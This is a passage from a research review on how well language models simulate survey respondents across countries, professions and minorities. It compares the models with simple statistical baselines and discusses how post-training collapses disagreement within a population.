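Writing the prompt in the local language sometimes brings a model's answers closer to a country's survey results when naming the country doesn't. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to answer as Jordanians choosing between freedom and security. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. When prompted in English, the model gave freedom a probability of 100%, even though the prompt named Jordan. When prompted in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79%. Jian and colleagues chose this unusually clear case as an illustration. Across 27 countries, local languages generally raised accuracy, but the gains were uneven, and the Llama 3 models became less accurate in Arabic-speaking countries.

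Eriksson and colleagues found that prompting newer models in the local language modestly raised the average correlation across 16 societies, by between 0.04 and 0.12. But in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's tests, older models given a country label matched the surveys better in English. Local-language prompts also made the simulated societies differ more in Eriksson and colleagues' tests. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, however, the added differences improved the match with the survey in only two of the four models.

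Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so only the country label in the prompt could distinguish them. For every point of difference between the two countries in the survey, the models' estimates differed by −0.02 to 0.10 points in English and by −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. A perfect model's estimates would differ by 1 point. None of the four models captured how Algerian norms differ from Saudi ones in either language, which raises the question of whether the answers to the Arabic prompt in the Jordanian example reflected Jordan specifically or the Arab world in general.

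### Predictions that need no language model

Wang compared the simulated averages with a simple alternative, the surveyed average of the other countries in the same region. For Denmark, this is the average of the answers from its Nordic neighbours. The table gives medians over the 42 questions. Wang converted every scale to 0–1 to make the questions comparable and ignored the sign of the level errors.

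| | Between-country correlation | Level error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B, full persona | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and income per head | 0.62 | 0.052 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the model's typical error was 1.8 points and the neighbours' was about 0.6. The neighbours were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Their advantage in ranking is less certain, because a persona with only a country label reached 0.52 and the bare-number scales had handicapped the model. Wang estimates that correcting for how far too high or low the model's answers were on each question would remove about 64% of its median error. The remaining error, roughly 0.65 points, would still be slightly larger than the neighbours', and the correction requires survey data.

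Researchers can use the neighbour average only if someone has surveyed the neighbours, so it isn't available for a question nobody has asked before. But most tests of simulated countries use questions from large international surveys, so the comparison is nearly always possible. Few studies make it, even though a correlation of 0.5 is less impressive when a region's average does as well.

Simple regressions also predicted individuals' answers better than the language models did. In Wang's main tests of two models, median individual-level accuracy was at most 0.028, compared with 0.210 for a regression on five facts such as age and income. Naming the ends of the scale raised the models' median from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 repeated questions. The countries whose average answers the models matched best were not the ones whose individual answers they matched best. The models matched Switzerland's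 averages much better than Israel's, but matched its individuals much worse. In the well-being study, a regression's predictions of a person's life satisfaction were off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 to 1.80 for the four language models. Both regressions had an advantage because they learned from real answers to the same survey, which the language models did not receive.

### Knowledge of a population or of its reputation

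When a model ranks countries correctly on trust in the police, as Qwen did with a correlation of 0.82, it may have absorbed enough evidence about Danes and Bulgarians to represent what they think. Or it may be repeating what people commonly say about Denmark and Bulgaria, which happens to be right in this case. Wang points out that the ranking alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Wang also cites a study of 49 cultures in which people agreed with one another about what each nation is like, but their descriptions did not match the nation's average personality.

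Some of the evidence suggests that models draw on a country's reputation when the prompt names it. Durmus and colleagues' model exaggerated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage, and its explanation relied on a familiar image of Russia. In the well-being study, the survey showed almost no effect of education on life satisfaction, but the models' answers showed a strong one, presumably because so many texts describe education as leading to a good life. Eriksson and colleagues' models did best on kissing and flirting, which people discuss, and worst on behaviour that people don't find worth discussing.

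An extra test by Eriksson and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked the models to estimate how people would have rated the scenarios twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with the actual changes between two surveys. The correlation was 0.24 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6, but both fell to about zero without the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones. It is well known that headphones have become normal, and this seems to be the only change these two models had learned. GPT-5.4 showed no correlation even with the headphone scenarios included. Gemini 3.1 Pro still reached 0.35 without them, so at least one model had learned something less obvious.

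Wang gives further evidence that the models rely on countries' reputations, but the answer format could also explain it. The models ranked countries well on trust in institutions, which the media often compare, and badly on health, household income and safety after dark, which people mostly judge from their own lives. All the questions in the second group had backward scales.

Neither reading easily explains why a model would miss the high life satisfaction of Latin Americans. The finding is well known, so a model that had absorbed either the surveys or the research about them should have reproduced it. Perhaps people write so much more about crime and poverty in Mexico and Colombia that the finding has little influence on the model's answers. That would fit the reputation reading, but a similar explanation could make almost any result fit it.

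The two readings may also overestimate what the models know. The average of a country's neighbours uses no data from the country itself, yet it ranks European countries with a correlation of 0.55. A model that knew only that Denmark is Nordic and Bulgaria is in the Balkans could do about as well. Unlike this simpler explanation, the two readings imply that a model can tell apart countries within a region, but the one clean test of this, on Algeria and Saudi Arabia, gave a negative result. Correlations within regions would be easy to compute from the data that Wang and Eriksson and colleagues already have.

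To separate knowledge from reputation, researchers would need to measure reputation. They could ask people in other countries to guess how Danes or Bulgarians answer each question, and then look at the questions where the guesses are wrong. If the model's answers to those questions match the survey, it has information about the population that outsiders lack, and if they match the guesses, it is repeating a reputation. A policy analyst studying trust in the police may not care which it is, as long as the ranking is right. But there is no established reputation for how Bulgarian employers react to a new training levy, so only knowledge of the population would help there.

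## The loss of disagreement within a country

A simulated sample can match a country's average answer and still misrepresent how much its people disagree. Suppose two governments each plan a levy on employers to pay for training, and a survey asks workers in both countries to rate their support from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

| Answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 45% |
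| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 10% |
| 6 | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 45% |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 3.8 |

Workers in country A are lukewarm, while 45% of those in country B strongly oppose the levy and another 45% strongly support it. If a model gets both averages right but moves every answer halfway towards its country's average, the within-country spread ratio is 0.5. In country B, the 1s become 3s and the 9s become 7s. An analyst who counts answers from 0 to 2 as strong opposition would find none in either country, and could advise country B's government to go ahead without negotiating. Comparing the averages with a survey wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the level error is zero in both countries.

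### Accuracy and spread in twelve countries

A ratio of 0.5 is realistic. Ziaei found it in the most accurate of 16 models, tested on 10,000 pairs. Each pair combined a real respondent to the World Values Survey with a question from it. The respondents came from Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Each model read about 60 words on the respondent's age, sex, values and religion, then answered the question with a number. Ziaei used eleven of the models as released and made the other five by further training two of those eleven on 15 other questions from the survey. The table shows some of the results.

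| Model | Answers that matched the respondent's | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| The same after supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, tuned on the survey | 53.0% | 0.62 |
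| Tulu 3 70B, tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 |

Every post-trained model made the simulated people too alike. The percentages of matching answers are also less impressive than they look. A program that ignored the personas and always gave the most common answer to each question would match 52.6% of the time, because people largely agree on some of the questions. Of the eleven released models, only GPT-4o did better, by 0.2 points. Always giving the most common answer in the respondent's own country would match 63.2% of the time, more than any of the models, even though it would show no disagreement within any country.

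For one question, respondents rated how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-tuned Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, which matched 79% of their real answers. The real average was 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya. GPT-4o's answers also did not vary. Neither model could therefore help an organisation planning a campaign against domestic violence understand the people it most needs to persuade.

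Tuning on the survey improved the simulated populations in one respect. Ziaei measured how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match the real one. For Tulu, this distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55 because tuning brought the averages closer to the real ones, although it also reduced the spread. Llama before post-training had too much spread and a distance of 0.52.

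These results all come from six test questions, which cover wife-beating, the importance of family, women as political leaders, homosexuality, confidence in religious institutions and confidence in the government. None is about work, training or the economy.

A larger and newer model did no better in Singapore. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* covers 27 questions on immigration and ethics, and reports that GPT-5.4 kept only 23% to 24% of the human standard deviation. The true share is probably somewhat higher. On one question, the simulated answers could only be 0, 1 or 2 and averaged 1.76, which requires a standard deviation of at least 0.43, but the study reports 0.31. It drew 30 answers for each persona and may have averaged them before calculating the standard deviation, which would remove the variation among each persona's answers.

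Still, the loss of disagreement is clear on some questions. Practically all simulated Singaporeans agreed that immigrants fill important job vacancies. The average and standard deviation of the real answers imply that about 53% of real Singaporeans agreed and 29% disagreed. A ministry that relied on the simulation would have expected almost no opposition to recruiting foreign workers to fill important vacancies.

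### Nigeria and the Western countries

The survey-tuned Tulu kept 70% to 87% of the spread in human answers in the five Western countries. It kept 60% in China, 55% in Brazil, 33% in Bangladesh, 28% in Indonesia, 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Great Britain's 87% is somewhat inflated because the British survey left out the question about wife-beating, and the model's answers to that question had no spread in any country. Counting it as zero would lower the British figure to about 73%.

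Accuracy alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. The model matched 68% of answers in Indonesia and 67% in Ethiopia, but only 53% in the United States. A model that always gives the same answer scores well where most people share that answer, so the countries with the most uniform simulated populations can have the highest accuracy.

The gap between Western and other countries opened during post-training. Before post-training, Llama's spread ratio was 1.21 in the Western countries and 1.22 in the others. Supervised instruction tuning lowered these to 0.81 and 0.43, and Ziaei's tuning on the survey left them at 0.76 and 0.33. Ziaei suggests that the gap exists because poorer countries are less represented in the training text, but did not measure this. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model had seen most of its text before the gap appeared. The model's knowledge of the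 two groups may also have differed from the start without showing in the ratios, because random variation counts as spread too.

The size of the gap depends on the model. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen models, it was at most 0.08 and disappeared after supervised tuning on the survey, when the ratio was 0.68 in both groups of countries. All other models with post-training had gaps of 0.20 to 0.43. Researchers therefore need to measure the spread in each country for the model they use.

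### How training towards one best answer removes spread

Suppose 60% of the people who fit a persona support the levy and 40% oppose it. A model that always answers "support" matches a real person 60% of the time, while one that answers in the right proportions matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Anyone who selects or trains models to match individual people's answers will therefore prefer the model that never answers "oppose".

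Reinforcement learning can have the same effect even when the reward takes account of how people's answers vary. Ziaei trained a Qwen model with a reward for each answer that rose with its share among real respondents. If the model answers "support" with probability q, its expected reward in the example is proportional to

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Expected reward is highest when the model gives the most common answer every time (q = 1), even though the reward seems to favour realistic populations. In Ziaei's test, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5% while the spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising expected reward itself. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this only counteracts the pressure towards a single answer and needs careful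 tuning.

Supervised training, by contrast, penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. In the example, the average penalty is lowest when q is exactly 0.6, so a model trained on many people's real answers should, in principle, also learn their disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this, since supervised tuning could bring a model's diversity closer to the target whether it started too low or too high.

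The loss probably comes from the training examples. Instruction tuning usually shows a model one good response to each request, and often takes those responses from a few sources. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through this process on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and questions about values. One version learned from the worked solutions of only two other models, and the variety of meaning in its answers fell by 62%. After its developers trained it further on examples from more sources, the loss compared with the original model shrank to 38%. Preference optimisation then removed much more variety from this second version than from the first, which had little left.

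People's preference for conventional answers makes the problem worse in preference optimisation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* cites evidence that people who compare two equally correct responses tend to choose the more typical one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows mathematically that training on such comparisons can turn a divided preference into a 100% preference for one response.

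### Why temperature and mixing recover little

Raising the temperature, which usually makes a model's answers vary more, did little for the survey-tuned Tulu. When Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1, only 3.7% of the answers changed, and the spread ratio went from 0.50 to 0.51.

The likely reason is that the other answers had almost no probability to begin with. A model gives each possible answer a score, and the odds between two answers are e^(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and found some score differences of 14 or more. At d = 14, the odds are about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting OpenAI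 allows. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17. Ziaei did not measure these scores in the survey models, but differences this large would explain why their answers barely changed.

Ziaei also tried mixing two models. The survey-tuned Tulu answered 95% of the questions, and Qwen 3.5 9B, which was not tuned on the survey, answered the other 5%, chosen at random. On the data held out for this test, the overall spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. The ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36 in Nigeria and from 0.29 to 0.53 in Indonesia.

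These gains may contain little information about Nigerians or Indonesians. If 95% of simulated Nigerians called wife-beating never justifiable and a random 5% called it always justifiable, the standard deviation would be 1.96, almost the same as the real 1.99. Yet the simulation would not reproduce who holds which view or the milder answers in between. In Ziaei's test, mixing reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions only from 0.54 to 0.51. A realistic population needs a spread ratio near 1, but adding noise can easily produce one too.

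The models seem to contain some information about disagreement that doesn't appear in their simulated respondents' answers. When Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to estimate directly what share of Americans would give each answer, its error was less than half as large as when it answered for 100 personas one at a time. A model can therefore estimate fairly well how divided a population is even when it simulates the population's members poorly.

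### Different people with the same persona

Two Polish factory workers with the same age, schooling and religion can disagree about a levy. With V for the answer, now a number, and B for the persona, the total variance of the answers is

Var(V) = Var(E[V | B]) + E[Var(V | B)]

The first term is the variation between the average answers of different personas, and the second is the variation among people who share a persona. Ziaei used real survey answers to estimate how much spread a perfectly informed model would have if it gave each persona its average answer. The standard deviation of its answers would be 0.31 times that of the real ones. The variance ratio is the square of this, so personas of this kind account for only about a tenth of the variance, and nearly all real disagreement is between people whom the prompt describes identically.

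Models reproduce little of that disagreement. Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and in 57% of cases GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. When a model hardly varies its answer for a given persona, its simulated population can vary only between personas, and a ratio well above 0.31 means that its answers differ more between personas than they should. The survey-tuned Tulu's ratios for the Western countries were about twice Ziaei's estimates, so even its apparently good ratios of 0.70 and more aren't a sign of realism. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, its ratios were below the estimates, which means that its answers didn't reflect differences the personas described.

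Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found the same exaggeration of differences between groups of Americans. They had three open models answer 59 questions about the economy as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal or very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes, both before and after post-training. The differences between these groups were about 70% as large as in reality before post-training and about twice as large afterwards. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) also reports that simulated groups differ too much from each other and that members of a group are too similar. It suggests that models treat a group's average as a trait of each member.

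In a simulated dispute about a training levy, a model might make every trade unionist support the levy and every small employer oppose it. An analyst would then overestimate the conflict between the two groups and miss the employers who might support a compromise. A model can exaggerate differences between groups within a country and still understate differences between countries, perhaps because people write more about how Democrats differ from Republicans than about how Kenyan attitudes differ from Nigerian ones.

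A simulation can get the percentages right on every question and still not produce a realistic population, because each person's answers are related to one another. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of answers to 100 questions in two American surveys. For each real person, they found the most similar simulated one, then compared the larger of these distances with those between real people. A perfect simulation would score about 1. On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real percentages did better, at 1.16, though that method had the advantage of using the real answers. Some settings and larger models, including GPT-5.4, brought the score close to or below that of random drawing, but none matched a statistical model that also used the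 real correlations between answers. Anyone looking for a coalition, such as workers who want more training but don't trust the government to run it, needs a simulation that gets these combinations right.

### Minorities and regions

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models describe groups as their members do or as outsiders do. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open-ended questions, and people outside it answered as they thought a member would. They then measured whether answers from four models from 2023, including GPT-4, were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

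The result depended on the group and the question. When simulated people were asked what life is like for them in America, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On political questions, the effect persisted for the first two groups, but much less so for White people. GPT-4, answering about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person might well imagine such an answer, but the opinions that people with impaired vision hold on immigration need not involve their eyesight.

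Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because people seldom state their own identity when they write, so text that names a group is often by someone outside it. In support, simulated Black men and women usually came closer to real ones when the prompt gave a typical name instead of the words "Black man" or "Black woman".

All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. One of them was trained on data without the usual moralising responses, so training on those responses can't be the only cause. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem for GPT-4, because its answers became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4, before their meanings were as varied as people's.

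The study covers only American groups and old models, but the explanation should apply to other countries. For instance, much English text about the Roma in Hungary is by people who are not Roma. A model asked to answer as a member of a minority may therefore give an outsider's idea of that group, much as a model asked to answer as someone from a country can repeat the country's reputation.

Researchers who omit the minority label to avoid the risk of caricature may lose the minority's opinion entirely. Suppose that 10% of a country's workers belong to a minority whose average support for the levy is 2, while everyone else's is 6. The national average is 5.6. A model that gives the minority the majority's opinion produces an average of 6, a level error of only 0.4, although it is wrong about the minority by four points.

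There is some evidence of such losses outside the United States. The Singapore study cites earlier work in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. In India, *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested which regional customs models choose when the prompt names no region. Random choice would give each of the five regions about 20%. The models, which included GPT-5.2, chose Central India 25% to 29% of the time and West India 13% to 18%. The paper suggests that this is partly due to the dominance of Hindi text and Bollywood films. The tilt is moderate, but a simulated "Indian" view of vocational training could also lean towards the Hindi-speaking states, and readers would not be able to tell from the national label.

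Checking a minority's simulated answers requires survey data on that minority, and national samples often contain few of its members. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 100 members of a minority that makes up 10% of the population. If their answers have a standard deviation of 3, the margin of error for their average is about 0.6 points. That is enough to detect the four-point error in the example, but not to confirm a difference between simulated and real minority workers that is smaller than the margin of error.

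## Simulating professional groups and reactions to policy

A ministry planning a training levy usually wants to know how vocational teachers see the current system, whether employers would support the levy, and whether a letter explaining it would change their minds. A simulation that accurately reproduces citizens' general attitudes to education can still get all of these more specific questions wrong.

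To answer as a Swedish teacher, a model has to know how Swedish teachers differ from other Swedes and from teachers elsewhere, and people write much less about either difference than about Swedes in general. Support for a proposal also depends on details such as who pays, and often nobody has polled people about them. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* puts models' error at about 4 percentage points on familiar American poll questions, such as Donald Trump's approval rating, but reports bad predictions on less familiar ones. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.) Predicting the letter's effect is harder still, because the effect is the difference between what employers think with the letter and without it, and this difference is often smaller than the errors models make about either.

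### Teachers' views of AI in 55 countries

*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) is an audit and the largest test of a simulated profession. Tao and Viberg also led the earlier test of country labels on the map of cultural values. The audit uses TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, in which 278,383 teachers in 55 countries and territories rated ten statements about AI in education from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Five describe benefits, such as help with lesson plans, and five describe risks, such as students passing off others' work as their own.

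Real teachers' views differed a lot between countries. Teachers in Vietnam, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan saw large benefits and small risks, while those in France and most Nordic countries saw small benefits and large risks. Teachers in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the Canadian province of Alberta rated both fairly high. This last pattern may partly reflect a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements, which raises both scores. That tendency can't explain the results in Vietnam or France, where one score is high and the other low.

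Tao and colleagues gave the statements to four models at two settings, one with a lot of reasoning before the answer and one with little or none, and counted these as eight models. They prompted the models to answer as a primary or secondary school teacher, either without a country or with one, such as "from Sweden". They ran each prompt ten times, and the answers hardly varied between runs.

Without a country label, every model overstated the benefits that teachers see, scoring close to or above the most enthusiastic country in the survey. Most also overstated the risks, and GPT-5.2's risk score was higher than any country's average. The typical simulated teacher saw great benefits and great risks, a combination that no surveyed country showed to this degree.

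The next table shows the results with a country label. The rank correlation compares only the order of the countries, while the between-country correlation also reflects their relative spacing. The error is the average distance from a country's surveyed score, in points on the four-point scale.

| Model and reasoning | Benefits: rank correlation | Benefits: error | Risks: rank correlation | Risks: error |
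|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2, none | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, high | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, low | −0.13 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 Fast, high | 0.30 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 Fast, none | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

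On benefits, Gemini 3 Flash ranked the countries far better than the other models but had the largest errors. Without reasoning, its error averaged 0.70 points, with a standard deviation across countries of only 0.17, so it probably overestimated the score by a similar amount in most countries. A ministry could use such a model to guess where teachers are most sceptical, but not to find out whether most teachers in a country are sceptical. The other models gave nearly the same benefit score for every country. When Claude 4.5 Haiku reasoned at length, naming the country slightly increased its error, from 0.33 to 0.38.

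More reasoning didn't reliably help either. It brought Gemini closer to teachers' views of benefits but further from their views of risks, and it made Grok worse on both.

Some of the overestimation may be due to timing. The teachers answered in the survey's 2023–24 round, and the models are more recent. If teachers have since become more aware of both the benefits and the risks, the models could be closer to today's teachers than the audit suggests. Such a change would explain high scores better than poor rankings, unless opinion has moved at very different speeds in different countries. The survey averages also leave out teachers who answered "I don't know", so they describe only those who had an opinion.

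Every prompt in the audit asked the model to answer as a teacher, so the results don't show whether the models capture anything specific to teachers. Researchers could repeat the audit with "a person from Sweden" in place of "a teacher from Sweden" and check whether adding the profession brings the answers closer to real teachers' views. They should also compare Gemini's ranking with a simpler method. Teachers' views cluster by region, with the Nordic countries on one side and Central Asia on the other, so predicting each country's views from the average of its neighbours might rank the countries about as well.

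### Support for policy proposals

*Synthetic Policymaking* reports much more favourable results for simulating reactions to policy proposals. It compares simulated and real opinion on existing and prospective policies in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and the prompts ranged from a general description of the country to detailed profiles of individuals. The simulated participants closely matched the real ones on whether they favoured a policy and which policies they preferred. GPT-4o did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5. As in other simulations, all the models' answers varied less than people's.

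This result is compatible with the teacher audit because the two studies compare different things. The audit tests whether a model can rank countries on one question, while the Gulf study correlates simulated and real support across policies. Suppose people in both Qatar and Saudi Arabia like free training courses and dislike a new fee. A model that predicts this ranks the policies correctly in each country, even if it cannot predict how Qataris differ from Saudis.

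Even general prompts predicted support well, possibly because people in many countries rank the policies in a similar order. Comparing the simulated Qataris' answers with those of real Saudis would test this. If the answers match real Saudis as well as they match real Qataris, the model has learned which policies are popular, but nothing specific to Qatar. Its predictions would still help a government choose between proposals at home, but they wouldn't be evidence that Qataris support a proposal more than Saudis do.

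Strategy&'s *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*, a consultancy's summary of an earlier study, describes surveys of real and GPT-simulated people in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the United States on sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. The simulated answers were broadly similar to the real ones, especially for Americans. But GPT tended to overestimate Americans' support for policies and underestimate support in the two Gulf countries. These errors would make Americans look keener on a policy than people in the two Gulf countries even where real support was the same.

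Some users care more about which objections they will face than about the level of support. *Augur* (2026) tests a system for simulating reactions to product and policy changes on 16 past cases with a record of the public's response. The simulated reactions included between 67% and 90% of the concerns people had raised, depending on which model judged the match. This is useful, but the measure doesn't penalise a simulation for adding concerns that nobody had. The simulations got the overall direction of the reaction right in 69% to 75% of cases. Always predicting opposition would have been right in 69%, because 11 of the 16 changes had met with a backlash.

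### Canada's AI strategy without a human benchmark

In June 2026, the Canadian government published a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which promises free AI training for everyone and more use of AI by businesses. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, simulated how Canadian adults would judge it. They took 3,200 profiles from the Canadian part of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills and had GPT-5-mini answer as each person. The personas included education, job, health, trust in others and use of digital technology. Each persona rated 20 policies from 1 to 6 on three questions: whether they supported the policy, whether it would improve AI literacy among Canadian adults, and whether it would benefit them directly.

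The simulated adults almost always expressed support, with 99.5% of their support ratings in the upper half of the scale. The share was 56.4% for personal benefit and 35.9% for AI literacy. Personas with less digital experience generally expected much less benefit. Benefit ratings were in the upper half 63.4% of the time among personas who often used digital technology at home, 47.0% among those who used it less, and 12.3% among the 48 who had never used a digital device. The exception was free introductory courses, which personas with little digital experience expected to benefit from more often than heavy users did.

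Das and colleagues call this pattern conditional endorsement, meaning that support for a policy's aim depends on how the government delivers the policy. They don't present the ratings as estimates of Canadian opinion, and they had no human ratings of the same policies for comparison.

Surveys of real people give reason to doubt the simulation's near-unanimous support, which was above 99% for using more AI in federal public services. In an earlier survey of 2,000 Canadians published in Policy Options, 42% supported government use of AI tools to clear bottlenecks in services and 32% opposed it. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026), 70% wanted the government to be cautious about adopting AI, while 20% wanted it to invest actively. Neither survey used the simulation's wording. The simulated policy included promises of privacy and human oversight, and a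 person can support it and still want caution. But wording alone seems unlikely to explain why about a third of people opposed government use of AI in the Policy Options survey and fewer than 1% did in the simulation.

The Angus Reid Institute also found that support for active adoption rose with household income, from 17% below C$50,000 to 33% above C$200,000. In the simulation, support hardly varied with education or employment, and most of the differences between people were in the benefit ratings.

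GPT-5-mini's answers have leaned in a similar direction where researchers could compare them with real people's. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that its simulated respondents reported more trust in others than real ones did, by about half a standard deviation, and also said the political system gave them more influence. People who trust others and feel heard might well welcome a government's plans. The simulated answers were also too uniform. When asked about their interest in politics, 89% of simulated respondents chose the same level, while the most common answer among real people accounted for 35%.

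Without a benchmark, the Canadian ratings are evidence about GPT-5-mini, which associates little digital experience with little expected benefit. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the personas stated digital use explicitly, so the steep decline may reflect the model's assumptions about those words. Giving the same personas the opposite level of digital use would show how far the ratings move, but this would measure only the strength of the model's assumption. Collecting more than 63,000 answers to each question leaves very little random error but does not reduce bias.

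Part of the gap between support and the other ratings comes from the questions. Many of the policies have little to do with teaching adults about AI. A programme for AI in health care, for example, was expected to do this in at most 0.6% of ratings. A sensible person could think the programme excellent and still say that it would not teach adults about AI.

The written answers are more useful because some contain claims that officials can check without knowing how many people agree. In one simulated conversation, the speakers worried that a payment for attending a course could reduce a participant's social assistance, which an official can check against the benefit rules. Others asked for paid training time, childcare and help by telephone, which would be reasonable topics for interviews with real people who have never used a computer. *Majority of Canadians Asked in Recent Survey Skeptical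 of Artificial Intelligence* (Strickland, 2026) reports that 68% of Canadians reject the idea that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from AI. This is consistent with the concern about unequal access, but it does not support the size of any simulated gap.

### Average support and treatment effects

A treatment effect is the difference that an intervention makes to an outcome. Write Y(1) for a person's answer with the intervention and Y(0) for the same person's answer without it. Nobody can observe both, so an experiment assigns people at random to receive the intervention or not, and compares the two groups. The average treatment effect is

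ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Suppose a ministry is choosing between two letters to employers about the levy. Letter A explains what the money will pay for, and letter B describes firms that already take part. The table gives average support, on a scale from 0 to 10, in an experiment and in a simulation of it.

| | Experiment | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Letter A | 5.1 | 5.5 |
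| Letter B | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Average of the three | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Effect of A | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Effect of B | +0.4 | 0 |

Based on the simulation, the ministry would send letter A and gain a quarter of what it could have gained with letter B, even though the simulation gets average support exactly right and no single average is off by more than 0.4 points. That is much less than the typical error in the simulations of European countries.

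The error in a simulated effect is the error in the average response with the intervention minus the error in the average without it. A model whose averages are two points too high in both conditions therefore gets the effect exactly right, but a model with only small errors gets the effect wrong if those errors differ between conditions. Accuracy about averages and accuracy about effects need separate tests. Whether a letter works better in Poland than in Portugal is even harder to predict, because the answer depends on four averages instead of two.

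### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, ran such a test on a real experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of 11 interventions meant to encourage action on climate change. One was a message that 99% of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the Earth. In another, people wrote a letter from their future selves. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which people could do tedious work online to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

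They simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are all small and now old. The prompt gave the person's country, age, education, household possessions and political views. It also gave the person's estimate of how many climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, which makes belief easier to predict. Simulated participants in an intervention group received the same text as in the experiment.

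Simulated belief and policy support looked plausible, with an average individual error of 15 to 18 points, only slightly worse than that of regressions trained on real answers. Individual errors on the tree-planting task were above 40 points, although the regressions did about as badly. The simulations ranked the countries only roughly correctly, with rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.39.

The treatment effects were much less accurate. This table shows the average error in the estimated effect of an intervention, in points.

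| | Belief | Policy support | Tree planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6.5 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
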